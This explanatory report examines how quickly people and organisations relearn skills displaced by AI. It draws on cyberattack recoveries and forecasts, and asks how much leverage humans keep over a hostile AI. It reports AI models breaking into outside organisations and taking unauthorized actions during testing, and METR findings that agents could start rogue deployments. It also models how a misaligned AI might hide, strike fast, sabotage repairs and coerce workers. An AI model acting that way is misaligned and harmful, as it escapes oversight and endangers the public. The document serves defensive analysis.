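Savings in relearning exist only for someone who once had the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for that case and notes that bringing back the practice AI displaced is a straightforward remedy in principle. The loss is also fairly easy to detect, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, uses the word "never-skilling" for students who rely on AI from the start. They have no earlier results for comparison, so their employer may not notice the missing skill until the AI is gone.

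Murre and Chessa report that Ebbinghaus needed 1,270 seconds to learn a set of lists he had never studied, but only 454 if he had gone through them 64 times the day before. The time saved was proportional to the number of repetitions. Each repetition took about 40 seconds and saved about 13 the next day. Partial training therefore still helps in an emergency, but it saves less time than it takes, and the saving shrinks as people forget.

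*Brainrot* (2026) describes a study in which Shen and Tamkin tested 52 novice software engineers. Those who worked with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They were not significantly faster either. People who take over from a machine have to read and correct unfamiliar work, so newcomers trained this way start out weak in the skills they would need most.

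AI does not always prevent learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on their own. The study is too small to prove much, but its result fits that of the Norwegian trainees, who were no worse after the AI was removed. The AI in these clinics marks suspicious spots while the doctor still handles the instrument and inspects the bowel. A new employee has much less to practise when a dispatch system writes the whole schedule.

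Full training can take years if practice is scarce. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which doctors needed about 325 examinations of men, or 539 of women, to reach an adequate detection rate. Their own trainees performed roughly 95 examinations in 11 months. At that pace, 325 would take about three years. At the experienced doctors' pace, 325 would take less than a year, so a newcomer's delay depends heavily on how many cases and instructors are available.

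### How long one person needs

Skills that people first learned in hours took from about half an hour to a few days to relearn, with accuracy and quality returning later than speed. The Norwegian study suggests that professional skills return within months at most, but only for doctors who had kept examining patients throughout. Nobody in these studies had left a complex job to AI for years and then taken it back.

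The dispatchers' relearning time has to be estimated from simpler tasks. The stitching students regained their speed in about 7 percent of the time their course had taken, whereas Ebbinghaus needed 79 percent of his original learning time after a month. For a job that takes a year to learn, those proportions would mean about four weeks and nine and a half months. Both estimates are crude, since the first ignores quality and the second comes from meaningless syllables, but they give a plausible range for someone who once did the job well. The six weeks in the earlier example would be about 12 percent of the original learning time, which is near the optimistic end. The half of the control room who joined after the changeover would need the full year, and longer if their only possible teachers were still relearning the job.

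## Organisations forced back to manual work or rebuilding lost skills

A company can take much longer to recover than any one of its employees. The power company's dispatchers might relearn their job in six weeks and still find that engineers have removed the hand controls from the substations, or that the only list of priority customers is on a server nobody trusts. Cyberattacks have forced several large organisations back to manual work, and official reviews and company statements record the dates of the stages of their recovery. Rebuilding computers caused much of the delay, while missing skill caused only some of it.

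### Ukrainian crews at the substations

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity distributor watched intruders take over their mouse cursors and open the circuit breakers at their substations. The intruders attacked two other distributors within about half an hour. The three attacks cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, based on interviews with staff. The US government attributes the attacks to Russian state hackers.

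Preparations may have begun 575 days earlier, with infected emails that Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates to May 2014. The intruders also planned ways to hinder the companies' response. They overwrote the software in the devices that let control rooms operate breakers remotely, and scheduled the backup power for phone systems and data centres to switch off. They also wiped computers and flooded one company's call centre with calls for three hours.

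Crews from the companies went to the substations, switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers by hand. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, the intruders were active at the company serving the Kyiv region from 15:30 to 16:30, and all its customers had power again by 18:56. All three companies restored service within three to six hours. More than two months later, crews still had to work the substations by hand because control room staff could not operate the breakers remotely.

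The crews could work the breakers by hand without first removing the intruders from the network, because a hacker cannot remotely stop someone standing next to a breaker from operating it. This is the clearest real case of people using manual work to defeat an opponent's efforts to prolong a blackout.

But the crews had nothing to relearn. SANS warned that utilities that rely more on automation might be unable to restore much of their system manually. Closing a breaker is also easier than matching supply to demand across a region, which the Ukrainian distributors did not have to do. Six hours is therefore a best case for the power company, and it applies more to the field crews than to the dispatchers. CISA's advice fits the dispatchers better. It recommends contingency plans that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation.

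### Norsk Hydro's retired machine operators

When hackers attacked the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, it had already lost some of the skills it needed. An employee had opened an infected attachment from a trusted customer in December 2018. Three months later, on 19 March, the attackers locked the files on thousands of servers and PCs and demanded a ransom in bitcoin (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*). Hydro refused to pay and shut down its network, which served 35,000 employees in 40 countries.

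Most factories could keep running at first because their production equipment was not directly connected to the company's IT platform. But they had lost their order books, and staff searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer data. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, one Belgian plant carried on almost normally because its sales manager, who distrusted the IT system, had printed all the orders every Monday and kept them in a ring binder. Hydro's hydropower stations escaped the attack because Norwegian regulations require companies to keep such systems separate from their office networks.

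Elsewhere, Hydro had automated some machines so thoroughly that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand. Retired employees came back and offered to help. Newspapers wrote that pensioners had saved the company, which Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, considers an exaggeration. Hydro concluded that it had removed "a few too many buttons" and that it made sense to bring back some manual controls.

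Hydro's worst-hit division makes extruded aluminium products such as window frames. Solsvik (2019) reported in *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* that it was back at half its capacity two days after the attack. A few days later, Hydro expected it to reach 60 percent by the Monday after the attack. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 12* (2019) put the division at 85 to 90 percent after 24 days, with many workarounds still in place. Most of the company went without normal computers for six to eight weeks, and rebuilding the systems took months in some places. Hydro estimated the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner.

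The division regained half its output in two days but needed three more weeks for most of the rest. The case shows that a missing skill can keep working equipment idle. It doesn't show how many days the relearning took, because nobody has published separate figures for machines that lacked a skilled operator and machines that lacked only a list of orders. It also shows that a company can recover lost skills for some years after it stops using them, as long as the people who had them are alive and willing to help.

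### Four months in Ireland

The cyberattack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), began when an employee opened an infected spreadsheet on 18 March 2021. The attackers released their ransomware on 14 May, and the HSE switched off all its computer systems to contain it. Doctors and nurses immediately went back to pen and paper, with severe disruption across the country. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, about half of the servers and applications were working again after a month, and the HSE had recovered every server and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications after 130 days.

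*Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, compares these times with international averages. The HSE took 57 days to detect the intrusion and 130 to restore service, against averages of 207 and 70. The 57 days are weak evidence of good detection, because they end on the day the attackers revealed themselves. PwC found that several earlier alerts had led to no investigation.

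Recovery was slow partly because the HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first. But the attackers published the key to the locked files after six days. PwC thinks recovery would very probably have taken much longer without the key, and that some data would have been lost for good, because the HSE only occasionally copied its backups to offline tape. The attackers also used simple, well-known methods, and did not target medical devices or destroy data on a large scale.

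Arguably, the services that still kept patient records on paper coped best. PwC takes this as a sign of how much the health service needs to modernise. But modernising also carries a risk, because an up-to-date hospital would have had less to fall back on unless it had kept paper procedures and practised them.

### A carmaker with nothing to fall back on

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) normally builds about 1,000 cars a day in Britain, according to *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025). When JLR shut down its IT systems worldwide at the start of September 2025 because of a cyberattack, production stopped too. More than three weeks later, JLR announced in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it had restored some invoicing, parts distribution and finance systems. The engine and battery plants restarted on 8 October, as JLR (2025) had announced the day before,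 and production returned to normal only by mid-November.

JLR's sales to dealers in the last three months of 2025 were 43.3 percent lower than a year earlier, though JLR (2026) attributes part of the fall to the time needed to ship cars worldwide and to the planned end of older Jaguar models. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack caused £1.9 billion of damage in total and affected 5,000 businesses, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025).

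JLR's workers were idle because the factories could not run without the computers. They still knew how to build cars after five weeks, so relearning faster would have done very little for JLR. The problem was entrenchment more than deskilling. At Hydro, where production ran separately from the office network, the worst-hit division was running at half capacity within two days.

| Organisation | From break-in to open attack | Partial operation | Full or nearly full recovery |
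|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian distributors | up to 575 days | power back in 3–6 hours | no remote control of breakers after more than 2 months |
| Norsk Hydro's worst-hit division | about 3 months | 50% after 2 days | 85–90% after 24 days |
| Irish health service | 57 days | paper the same day, half of applications after a month | 130 days |
| Jaguar Land Rover | — | engine and battery plants after 5 weeks | about 11 weeks |

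### Attack speed and recovery speed

Intruders have become much faster since these attacks. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures *breakout time*, the time from an intruder's first entry to the first move into another part of the network. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. A later CrowdStrike report (2026) describes a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. Many criminals break into a network and then hand it over to a second group that carries out the attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that the median time to that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Both companies sell protection against such attacks and base their figures on their own cases, so intruders may be slower on other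 networks.

Breakout is only an early step in an attack, so it is misleading to divide Ireland's 130 days by 29 minutes and conclude that attackers are about 6,500 times faster than the people who repair the damage. The Irish intruders took 50 days to get from the first infected PC to the HSE's servers, and seven more to release the ransomware. At the average speed of 2025, the first step would have taken half an hour. Recovery would have been no slower, but the defenders would have lost most of their warning time. One hospital and Ireland's Department of Health used that time to block the attack on their own networks a day before the ransomware struck.

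Faster intrusion therefore mainly reduces the chance of preventing an attack. Recovery takes longer when an attack damages the means of recovering, and attackers have begun to target those too. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that go after backups, the systems that control who can log in, and the software that runs many virtual computers on one machine. Hydro rebuilt its locked machines from backups and Ireland had the attackers' key, but an organisation with neither would have to rebuild from nothing.

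Some intruders stay hidden for months. Mandiant found a median of 122 days in cases of espionage and of North Korean workers hired under false identities. A misaligned AI with long-term aims would have reasons to stay hidden like a spy until it was ready, and then to act as quickly as the fastest criminals. Kutscher also says that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most still come from basic human and organisational failures. These are therefore the speeds of criminals with good tools, and a capable AI could be faster.

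If an AI could make its position irreversible just by taking over computer networks, it might need only hours or days, and only the Ukrainian distributors in the table would have recovered in time. Relearning speed could still matter if the AI also had to keep a physical system, such as a region's electricity supply, shut down for weeks. The intruders in Ukraine tried to do this, but the distributors restored power within hours, even though the malicious software was still in their systems.

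### When nobody remembers how to make something

Organisations that lost the knowledge itself, without being attacked, have often taken years to regain it. The best-known case is Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by US submarines. When the government began a programme in 2000 to extend the warhead's life, it needed new Fogbank, but the original plant had closed years before, partly because the material is very hazardous. According to Godsberg's *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*, the weapons laboratories no longer knew how to make Fogbank because its makers had kept poor records and many of the scientists had retired.

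Workers completed the first refurbished set of parts in 2008, after technical problems had delayed the work for more than a year, according to Arms Control Wonk's *W76 LEP Back on Track* (2008). Officials would not confirm that Fogbank was the cause. Los Alamos National Laboratory later reported that engineers had rebuilt the old process, but the new material was not good enough. One of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that modern cleaning methods removed, and the finished product depended on it. The original makers had not known this, so even perfect records of what they knew would have left it out.

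Poor management, as well as lost knowledge, contributed to the delay. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, a March 2009 report by the US Congress's auditors, concluded that the agency in charge had not adequately addressed one of the programme's highest risks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation took this as evidence that poor planning and management did at least as much harm as the shortage of trained staff. The Center was arguing against politicians who used Fogbank to demand new weapons and factories, but the auditors' finding supports its point. A well-run programme would have started work on Fogbank earlier, leaving more time for failed attempts.

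Stinger production was slow to restart for more ordinary reasons. The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, and the US military had not bought new ones for about 18 years when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and demand surged. Raytheon, the manufacturer, brought back retired employees, some in their seventies, to teach new workers how to build a missile designed in the 1970s. The company expected deliveries to take about 30 months, largely because it had to set up the factory and train people. Some of the original electronic parts were also no longer sold.

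Navigation by the stars was much easier to bring back. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching it when satellite positioning seemed to make it unnecessary, then reintroduced it in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack the satellites' signals. The Navy took far longer to decide to restore the skill than to start teaching it. The new lessons took only a few hours, enough to explain the method but not to make anyone skilled at it. Sextants and printed star tables were still available, and the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, had never stopped teaching the subject.

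Organisations resumed rough manual operation within hours or weeks when they still had the people who knew the work and the equipment those people needed. Rebuilding a product that nobody had made for decades took years, because organisations had to recover suppliers, machinery and unwritten knowledge as well as individual skill. The power company falls between these cases. Half its staff once did the job, and power stations and substations still exist. If it waits another 15 years before cutting off the AI, most of those people will have retired, and it will be in a position closer to Raytheon's.

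### How fast a factory forgets

*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) uses production records for a whole series of aircraft, whereas most evidence on how fast organisations forget comes from single episodes. The records cover the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that Lockheed built from about 1970 to the early 1980s. Manufacturers normally need less labour for each aircraft as they gain experience. But when Lockheed cut production sharply in the mid-1970s, the labour needed for each aircraft rose again, which the usual learning curve cannot explain.

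Benkard's model lets experience fade:

Eₜ₊₁ = δEₜ + qₜ

Here E is the company's stock of experience, measured in aircraft, q is the number it builds in a period, and δ is the share of earlier experience that survives to the next period. In the usual model δ is 1, so a company loses no experience. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 39 percent of its experience each year, or roughly 4 percent a month. To keep its experience at 100 aircraft, Lockheed would have had to build about four a month.

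If a company with the same rate of loss stopped the work, it would keep 61 percent of its experience after a year, 37 percent after two and 2 percent after eight, which is how long the power company's AI ran dispatch. Performance would fall less than experience. A common rule of thumb in aircraft manufacturing is that each doubling of experience cuts labour per aircraft by a fifth. By that rule, a one-year stop raises the labour needed by 17 percent, and an eight-year stop makes it about 3.6 times as high. The true increases are probably larger, because learning curves fitted without accounting for forgetting tend to underestimate how much experience helps.

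An organisation that has forgotten nearly everything can therefore still do the work, but slowly and expensively. A factory can make up for lost skill by taking longer over each aircraft. Dispatchers cannot take 3.6 times as long to balance a grid, because supply and demand have to match all the time. They could simplify the job by cutting off some customers in rotation, or bring in more people if any are available.

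Lockheed's 39 percent figure needs adjusting before it is applied to a control room. Much of Lockheed's forgetting happened because it laid off workers and moved others to new jobs when production fell. The power company kept its staff at first, and those who remain from that time may remember more than Lockheed's figure implies. But half of its current staff joined after the AI took over, so it has also lost a lot of experience through turnover. A company can slow this loss by keeping some experienced people on, even if they rarely do the old job.

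### Help from outside

Each of these organisations recovered with help from people and institutions the attack had not affected. A Microsoft specialist spent three weeks at a Hydro plant in Hungary, and colleagues went to Oslo. The Irish army helped organise the health service's response. Automotive Logistics reported that the British government would support JLR with a £1.5 billion loan, while JLR arranged to pay suppliers early. Electricity still reached the Ukrainian substations because the rest of the grid kept running.

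An AI that attacked many companies at once would force them to compete for the same help. If 30 power companies needed the same 60 retired dispatchers, each would get two on average, and many of those dispatchers might not know the local network. Each company would then recover more slowly than if it alone had been attacked. Most organisations could still restore some service, because operating breakers by hand does not require outside experts, but the later stages of recovery would be delayed most.

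The attackers also had limited aims. Ransomware groups want to be paid, so they gain little from a victim that can never recover. The Ukrainian intruders did no major damage to the grid itself, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Hydro's staff knew their attackers still had access to the company's systems and were probably following the news, so they kept some details of the recovery secret. A misaligned AI seeking permanent control would have much stronger reasons to use such access to sabotage repairs.

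These recovery times could still have been shorter. Hydro inspected and cleaned every computer before putting it back into service, and JLR restarted in careful phases. Companies fighting for survival might accept more risk and restart sooner. But if a company skipped those checks against a capable AI, it could reconnect a system the AI still controlled, and would then have to start again.

Published accounts also over-represent organisations that survived, because a bankrupt company usually has nobody left to commission a review of how its staff tried to work manually. KNP, a British haulage group more than 150 years old, went into administration in 2023, a few months after a ransomware attack, and about 700 people lost their jobs. Ireland's health service and JLR were too important for their governments to let them fail, and Hydro could absorb a loss of 800 million kroner.

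## What current AI systems can do, and what they still need people for

People carried out the attacks on the Ukrainian distributors, Hydro and Ireland's health service. In 2026, AI systems broke into outside organisations without their developers intending it, which gives some direct evidence of where AI stands relative to the contested range. Besides being able to break in, a hostile AI would need electricity, chips and repairs, and for now AI depends on people for all of them.

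### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including one not yet released, had together hacked into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to the Korea Times' *AI industry debate*.

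Anthropic later found a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released versions. The incidents are therefore better evidence of ability than of hostile aims.

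A break-in can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch that included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which nobody identified until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A power company that hasn't detected an intruder has no reason to start retraining its dispatchers, so a hostile AI could use a seven-month delay to prepare while human skill continued to fade.

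The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during the institute's own cyber testing. Anthropic did not cover that incident in its September assessment but planned to examine those transcripts too.

AI is probably already in the contested range for one task, breaking into an organisation with ordinary defences. Hydro's attackers also broke in, but the company was back to most of its normal output within a month.

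### From a break-in to loss of control

According to The Korea Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that, without more work on safeguards, a swarm of cooperating AI agents could gain control of the internet within six to twelve months. That much computing power would give the swarm the base beyond human reach that the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario need, though it would still run on electricity that people generate. The warning is a forecast, but Amodei can see unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that he gave it while urging the whole industry to slow down.

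METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going once people begin to look for it.

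*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had just raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. METR's best guess was that "low" was right for the models of July 2026, mainly because their capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report, so it is not an independent measurement.

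The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds early signs of some of the abilities that loss of control would require, but not at a level that would make it possible. It calls the risk "unusually ambiguous". The AI systems of mid-2026 were therefore probably still at a level where society as a whole would almost certainly win a conflict with them. This protection weakens as models improve, because it depends on their limited capabilities.

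### Where the models still fall short

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a human professional needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July 2026 the best models had reached the top of the scale, somewhere between 12 and 24 hours, and METR had run out of tasks that were hard enough. METR was still describing the problem in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

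A long time horizon can make a model seem more capable of working on its own than it is. The tasks are cleanly specified software problems, the kind of work AI does best. The people who set the human times were also new to the code, and Wiblin thinks someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth as long. The horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. By METR's rule of thumb, models always complete about a third of the tasks of that length, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest.

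Suppose a takeover required five steps of that difficulty, and the AI's success at each was independent of the others. With one attempt at each step, the AI would have about a 3 percent chance of completing all five. Even with unlimited attempts, its chance would be only 13 percent, because some steps of that difficulty would be beyond it however often it tried. The real odds could be better, since a good planner would look for a route that avoided the hardest steps, but it would first have to recognise which steps those were.

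Messier work is harder for the models. Wiblin describes several experiments meant to measure the difference, including simulated vending machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real cafe and shop where AI managers have to deal with employees, suppliers and official paperwork by themselves. As of July 2026, AI still struggled to run a business. He considers the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting when AI will match people in every area.

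Cotra similarly wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026 that AI agents outperformed human experts on one-shot tasks but succeeded less often than people on long, open-ended projects. She attributed this to the agents being worse at learning on the job and using long-term memory flexibly. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, could not yet run a vending machine at a profit.

Taking over a society and keeping it would be a very long, open-ended project. An AI with these weaknesses might break in easily but adapt badly when people changed their response, giving them more time to relearn the skills they needed. But public evidence may understate what AI can do, because AI companies have stronger models that they use only internally.

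Wiblin reports that AI improves fastest at work a computer can check automatically, because developers can then train a model on huge numbers of its own attempts. Breaking into a network provides that kind of feedback because each attempt works or fails within minutes, while keeping a hostile population under control for ten years provides very little. An AI trained this way is likely to be much better at starting a conflict than at keeping what it gains.

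### What would happen if the people left

Cotra has proposed a way to measure how much AI still needs people. In another 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to a sector's output if everyone who worked in it disappeared. Let B be the output when people and AI work together, A the output of AI alone, and W the output of the human workers alone. Her thresholds are then:

| Threshold | What it means | Condition |
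|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI alone can produce something, however slowly | A > 0 |
| Parity | Losing the AI would cost more output than losing the people | A > W |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if the people left | A > B |

Farming has not even reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters have raised yields enormously, but without people to run them, the harvest would be zero. Chess is far beyond supremacy, because a human partner can only slow a program down.

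Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, meaning everything needed to build and run AI systems, including power plants, chip factories and the machines inside them. She thinks AI is close to adequacy in research but probably has not reached it. If huge teams of agents replaced every human researcher today, she would expect them to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks. She is unsure, partly because no company would hand its research to AI systems that were barely adequate, so the first adequate ones may go unnoticed. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as companies used AI in more places and built enough robots for it to operate. Cotra thinks that once AI reached supremacy in production, armies would be fully automated too, and taking over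 the world would be trivial for it.

W is fallback capacity, or what people can do without AI, so deskilling can bring parity closer even if AI doesn't improve. Suppose an electricity grid can deliver 100 units with people and AI together, 50 with people alone and 30 with AI alone. Losing the people would cut delivery by 70 units, and losing the AI would cut it by 50. If ten more years without practice leave people able to deliver only 25 units alone, losing the AI would cut delivery by 75, so the AI would have reached parity without getting any better. Relearning can reverse that change, but it can't affect adequacy, which depends only on what AI can do by itself.

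Self-sufficient AI, in Cotra's sense, corresponds roughly to adequacy in production. As she explained in her January post in Planned Obsolescence, people can delay it by keeping physical jobs. An AI might be able to run a power plant through robots, but if people were still running the plant when everyone died, the AI might not be able to build the robots before the power failed. A company that keeps people working in its plants therefore preserves both their skills and the AI's dependence on them. Cotra doubts that many companies will do this. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, within a couple of years of the technology being ready.

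### What people can withhold

People have leverage over an AI that depends on their work, because they can refuse to do it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics and self-driving cars, agrees.

How quickly a refusal to work would hurt the AI depends on which work people stopped doing. If chip makers stopped, an AI could keep running for years on the chips it had. Many AI chips are still in full use six to eight years after manufacture, according to Wiblin, and Cotra points out that an AI could run more copies of itself on the same hardware by making its software more efficient. If technicians stopped repairing cooling systems and transformers, data centres would fail one after another, probably over weeks or months. If a data centre lost its outside power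 supply, it would stop as soon as its batteries and generator fuel ran out.

Dispatchers at the power company control the strongest form of leverage, the AI's electricity supply. If they can run the grid by hand, they can cut off a data centre and keep the hospitals supplied. If only an AI knows how to balance the grid, people may have to choose between leaving the hostile system running and blacking out the whole region, and they are likely to hesitate. If the dispatchers need six weeks to relearn the skill, there could be six weeks in which nobody dares to cut the power. This would be true even if the AI were far better than people at every kind of desk work, so long as it still needed their electricity. The leverage is weaker against an AI whose copies are spread over many countries or hidden among servers that people need for other things.

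Cotra cautions that an AI that depends on people could still take over and keep power. Human rulers have always depended on the people they rule, and some have held power for decades. An AI could pay its workers, threaten them, or let them believe they were working for an ordinary company. To resist, workers would have to know whom they were working for and expect enough others to refuse too. They would also have to be able to live without the AI's services, which again depends on fallback capacity.

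People's leverage shrinks as the AI needs fewer of them. Ten million workers are hard to coerce at once, but Cotra worries that when an AI needs only a few thousand, or a few hundred, prisoners or willing helpers would be enough. She and Lee also discuss an intermediate stage in which people with no special training wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical work an AI tells them to. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though it would take tens of millions of workers and he hopes they would not put up with it. Deskilling would make this arrangement easier for the AI, because people who only follow instructions are easier to replace than an engineer who alone understands a turbine, and so have less power to bargain.

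### Robots, repairs and unwritten knowledge

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of it existing within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that physical machines spread more slowly than people expect. He once reported on small delivery robots that drove along pavements and already worked well. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere, perhaps because they needed too much human help and earned too little. Humanoid robots are harder to build. They can dance, but they lack the touch and fine control of a human hand. Lee estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to the 100 million or more cheap, durable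 robots he thinks could replace people.

Cotra suspects that today's robots have adequate bodies but poor AI, so better AI could make existing designs useful. Manufacturers already build thousands or tens of thousands a year. If they built 10,000 in the first year and doubled production annually, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and passed 100 million a little over three years later. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so her ten-year forecast is at least arithmetically possible.

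But the calculation assumes that the robots keep working. Lee gives the example of one that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out. If every robot failed after a week and nobody repaired it, production in the tenth year would keep only about 98,000 robots working at a time. He therefore expects companies to prefer simple specialised machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job and to hire people for the rest. People would do only a small share of the work, but AI could not manage without them. The remaining work is also scattered around the world, so an AI that needed ore from a mine in Chile would need somebody at that mine.

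Lee's other objection concerns *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. An AI that got rid of those workers would need time to learn their skills, just as humans need time to relearn lost ones. As with Fogbank, even complete records might not be enough.

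Cotra has two answers. Chip companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this knowledge while the workers are still there to supply it. And a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first answer also involves deskilling, because the same years of automation that teach an AI the job take practice away from the people who know it. The second depends on how much time the AI has. It could spend years on trial and error if it controlled a working economy, but not if its only power plant had just broken down.

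She also thinks an AI might avoid the robot problem by inventing tiny self-copying machines modelled on living things. Neither she nor Lee can rule this out, though Lee suspects it would take decades. If it becomes possible soon, humans could lose their leverage without the warning that a growing robot industry would give.

### How soon human leverage could end

The answer depends largely on how fast AI research speeds up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration and that growth in training compute does not explain it. This pace would shorten the contested range unless people's defences sped up too.

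People still direct the work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress only doubled. They may have overestimated the help, or the parts of the work that AI does not speed up may hold back the rest. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's admission that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),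 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and adds that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts in November 2026, relying mainly on an estimate of this kind of acceleration. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every author expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the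 podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Neither forecast gives a date for the end of human leverage, because an AI that can replace researchers can't necessarily replace electricians. If the AI Futures Project is right and a good enough robot follows in 2028, Lee's 10 to 20 years of manufacturing would keep people necessary until between 2038 and 2048. On Cotra's forecast, human leverage would more likely than not have ended by 2036, and an AI that could outthink every engineer might find a faster way to replace people. For eight years or more, people could face AI systems that were better than them at planning, persuasion and hacking but still needed them to keep the electricity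 running. Control over electricity would be one of people's few remaining advantages. On Erdil's forecast, AI would learn to do both research and physical work later, and perhaps closer together, so people would have longer to prepare and might spend less time relying on physical leverage alone.

The forecasts also have different implications for training. A new dispatcher who starts a year of training in January 2027 would finish at about the time the AI Futures Project expects AI to have overtaken the best researchers. A programme that took two years to design and fund would produce its first graduates well after that. If Erdil is right, the same programme could train ten classes before 2040, and the oldest members of the control room could teach most of them before retiring.

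## Scenario analyses and crisis exercises

No government has yet had to decide whether to respond to a hostile AI by switching off AI systems that its economy depends on. Researchers have studied that decision through crisis exercises, in which people act out a government's response, and through papers that work out which responses could succeed. Records of real emergencies are better evidence, because the AI and the attack in these exercises and papers are invented. Unlike games and laboratory studies, though, they consider that people who are able to stop a hostile AI may decide not to because the shutdown would do too much damage.

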